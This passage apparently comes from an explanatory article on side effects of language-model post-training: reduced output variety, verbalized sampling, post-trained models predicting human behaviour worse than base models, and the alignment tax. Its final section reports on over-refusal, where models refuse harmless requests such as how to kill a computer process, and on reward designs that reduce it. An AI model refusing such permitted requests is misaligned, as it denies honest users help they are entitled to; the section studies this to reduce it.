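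By this standard, the lowest average similarities between different models are hardly higher than the similarity between two different ideas. But a large share of outputs can still use the same idea. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 80.5 percent of 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models used a river.

Nobody yet knows whether people's answers would vary more than the models' answers, because neither group has a reliable set of human answers to the same requests. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some but suspected that language models had written most of them. The similarity also does not show that post-training is responsible. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared training data and model-written text as possible causes, but leave the question open.

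### Getting variety back

The remedy that Zhang and colleagues propose, verbalized sampling, needs no training. The user asks for several answers with a probability for each, for example "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities". The most typical reply to a request for one joke is a particular joke, but the most typical reply to this request is a varied list. The table gives average variety scores, where 100 is the maximum:

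| Task | One answer per request | List of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

More than half of each gain comes from asking for a list. Human raters also found the answers with probabilities the most varied, though for jokes the difference from a plain list was small. Both methods lowered quality somewhat, but less so in larger models.

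The extra variety can be useful for training. GPT-4.1 wrote 1,000 mathematics questions with each method, another model solved them, and the researchers finetuned Qwen3-4B-Base on the solutions. Its average score on three mathematics tests fell from 40.7 to 34.5 when the questions were requested one at a time, but rose to 42.1 when they were requested in lists and to 45.5 with verbalized sampling.

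The benefit of other prompts is less clear. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid the metaphor that most models would choose. The most common idea fell from 48 percent to about 35 percent of the answers they could classify, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which was not statistically significant.

Jiang and colleagues tried min-p sampling, a way of choosing tokens that its developers say increases variety, but 61 percent of pairs of responses still had a similarity above 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that this result is weak evidence about other remedies, because the original human evaluations of min-p show no gain in variety when reanalysed.

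Developers can also change the training to make output more varied. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes DivPO, which favours good but rare answers when selecting preference data, and CRPO, which rewards novelty and surprise as well as usefulness.

### Imitating people

Some researchers use language models in place of survey respondents or experiment participants. If 60 percent of people would answer yes to a question, a model that always answers yes gives the most common answer but misrepresents the population. *SimBench* (2025) reports that base models were more accurate on questions where people disagreed, while instruction-tuned models were more accurate where people agreed.

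Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) ran the largest comparison so far, reported in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. They assembled transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and measured how much probability models gave to each person's responses. Base models predicted people better than their post-trained versions in almost every comparison. The average effect was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models.

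The gap has grown with newer models. For instruction-tuned Qwen models, it rose from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, although the base models kept getting better at predicting people. Lost variety can't fully explain the gap. If post-training had only made the models more certain of the same choices, their most likely response would have matched people's responses as often as before, but it did not.

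*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) tested how well 120 pairs of base and post-trained models predicted 10,050 human decisions in games with several rounds, such as bargaining. The base model predicted better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. Telling the models to predict what a human would do did not eliminate this advantage.

In one-round games, the post-trained models were the better predictors of people's choices about four times as often as the base models, and for choices between lotteries, about twice as often. The researchers suggest that post-training shifts predictions towards what people should do in theory. That helps in simple one-round games, where theory describes people fairly well, but not after several rounds, when people retaliate or return favours.

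Researchers often try to make models more realistic by describing the person the model should imitate. When Binz and colleagues added details such as age, nationality and education, predictions of individual responses changed by at most 0.02 standard deviations in either direction. Verbalized sampling did better at matching the responses of a group. When GPT-4.1 used it to play people whom another model was asking to donate to charity, its donations resembled the human distribution about as well as those of a small model finetuned on real conversations.

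Post-training can also make models behave more like people when it is designed to. Centaur, a model finetuned on human responses from psychology experiments, predicted people's behaviour 0.28 standard deviations better than its base model on tasks outside its training data. A base model or one finetuned on human behaviour is therefore usually a better starting point for simulating people than an ordinary assistant.

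### The alignment tax

InstructGPT is the best-known example of an alignment tax, the loss of other abilities during post-training. RLHF made it worse than GPT-3 on the reading comprehension tests SQuAD and DROP, on HellaSwag, and on French-to-English translation.

Ouyang and colleagues reduced these losses by adding a term for ordinary pretraining text to the objective:

E[reward − KL penalty] + c × E[log p(pretraining text)]

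The constant c sets the weight of the added term. For example, an update that makes the model worse at predicting French now lowers the objective even if none of the requests in RLHF involve French. Adding the term recovered most of the lost performance and took the model past GPT-3 on HellaSwag, though it still trailed on the other three. Strengthening the KL penalty, which covers only the requests used in RLHF, worked less well.

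Researchers still find such losses in newer models, but they vary a lot. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) reports scores at two strengths of alignment:

| Model | Test | Strength 0 | Strength 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 57.0 | 54.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | TruthfulQA | 54.3 | 61.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 82.2 | 65.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | TruthfulQA | 56.4 | 61.1 |

Qwen's mathematics score fell by almost 17 points, though the paper calls the loss of reasoning ability slight. Such a large loss may be unusual, since Harmon and colleagues found mostly low to moderate forgetting in published models.

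Post-training sometimes improves abilities it might be expected to damage. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) found that reasoning models beat their base models at recalling structured knowledge, which requires working through a hierarchy to reach a fact. *LiveFact* (2026) reports that instruction tuning clearly helped Llama 3.1 on a test of detecting fake news. However, Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 61.1 percent, close to the post-trained version's 63.6, and scored higher in one setting, 83.1 to 60.3.

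Instruction finetuning and RLHF no longer cause a general drop in ability, as they did for small models in 2022, but developers still have to check for losses on particular tasks. Outsiders can't check the leading closed models for these losses because there are no public base versions to compare them with.

### Refusing harmless requests

Safety training can also cause over-refusal, in which a model refuses requests that only look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a process on a computer. Even careful training can produce over-refusal if the model must either answer fully or refuse. If helping a malicious user counts as ten times as bad as turning away an honest one, refusing is better whenever the chance of malice exceeds 1 in 11. At that threshold, the model turns away ten honest users for each malicious one.

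For GPT-5, OpenAI changed the training reward to depend on the safety of the answer rather than on a guess about the user's intent, as *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes. The model first learns from examples that include reasoning about OpenAI's safety policies. In reinforcement learning, the reward then penalises unsafe content in proportion to its severity and gives credit for helpfulness, including indirect help such as suggesting a safer alternative.

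Suppose someone asks how a dangerous virus spreads and how to grow it. Using made-up scores, we might give a complete answer 1 point for helpfulness and subtract 3 for severity of harm, totaling −2. A refusal scores 0. An answer that explains how the virus spreads and how to avoid infection, but leaves out the laboratory steps, might score 0.6. Training that includes only the first two options favors refusal, but training that also rewards partial answers favors the safe explanation.

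OpenAI reports that, on requests with both harmless and harmful uses, GPT-5 was safer and substantially more helpful than o3, which had been trained to refuse. GPT-5's remaining unsafe answers were also less severe. The two models differ in many other ways, but OpenAI also found benefits in controlled experiments. In similar work by other researchers, *ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps the refusal for harmful requests but steers the model to explain it and offer a constructive alternative.
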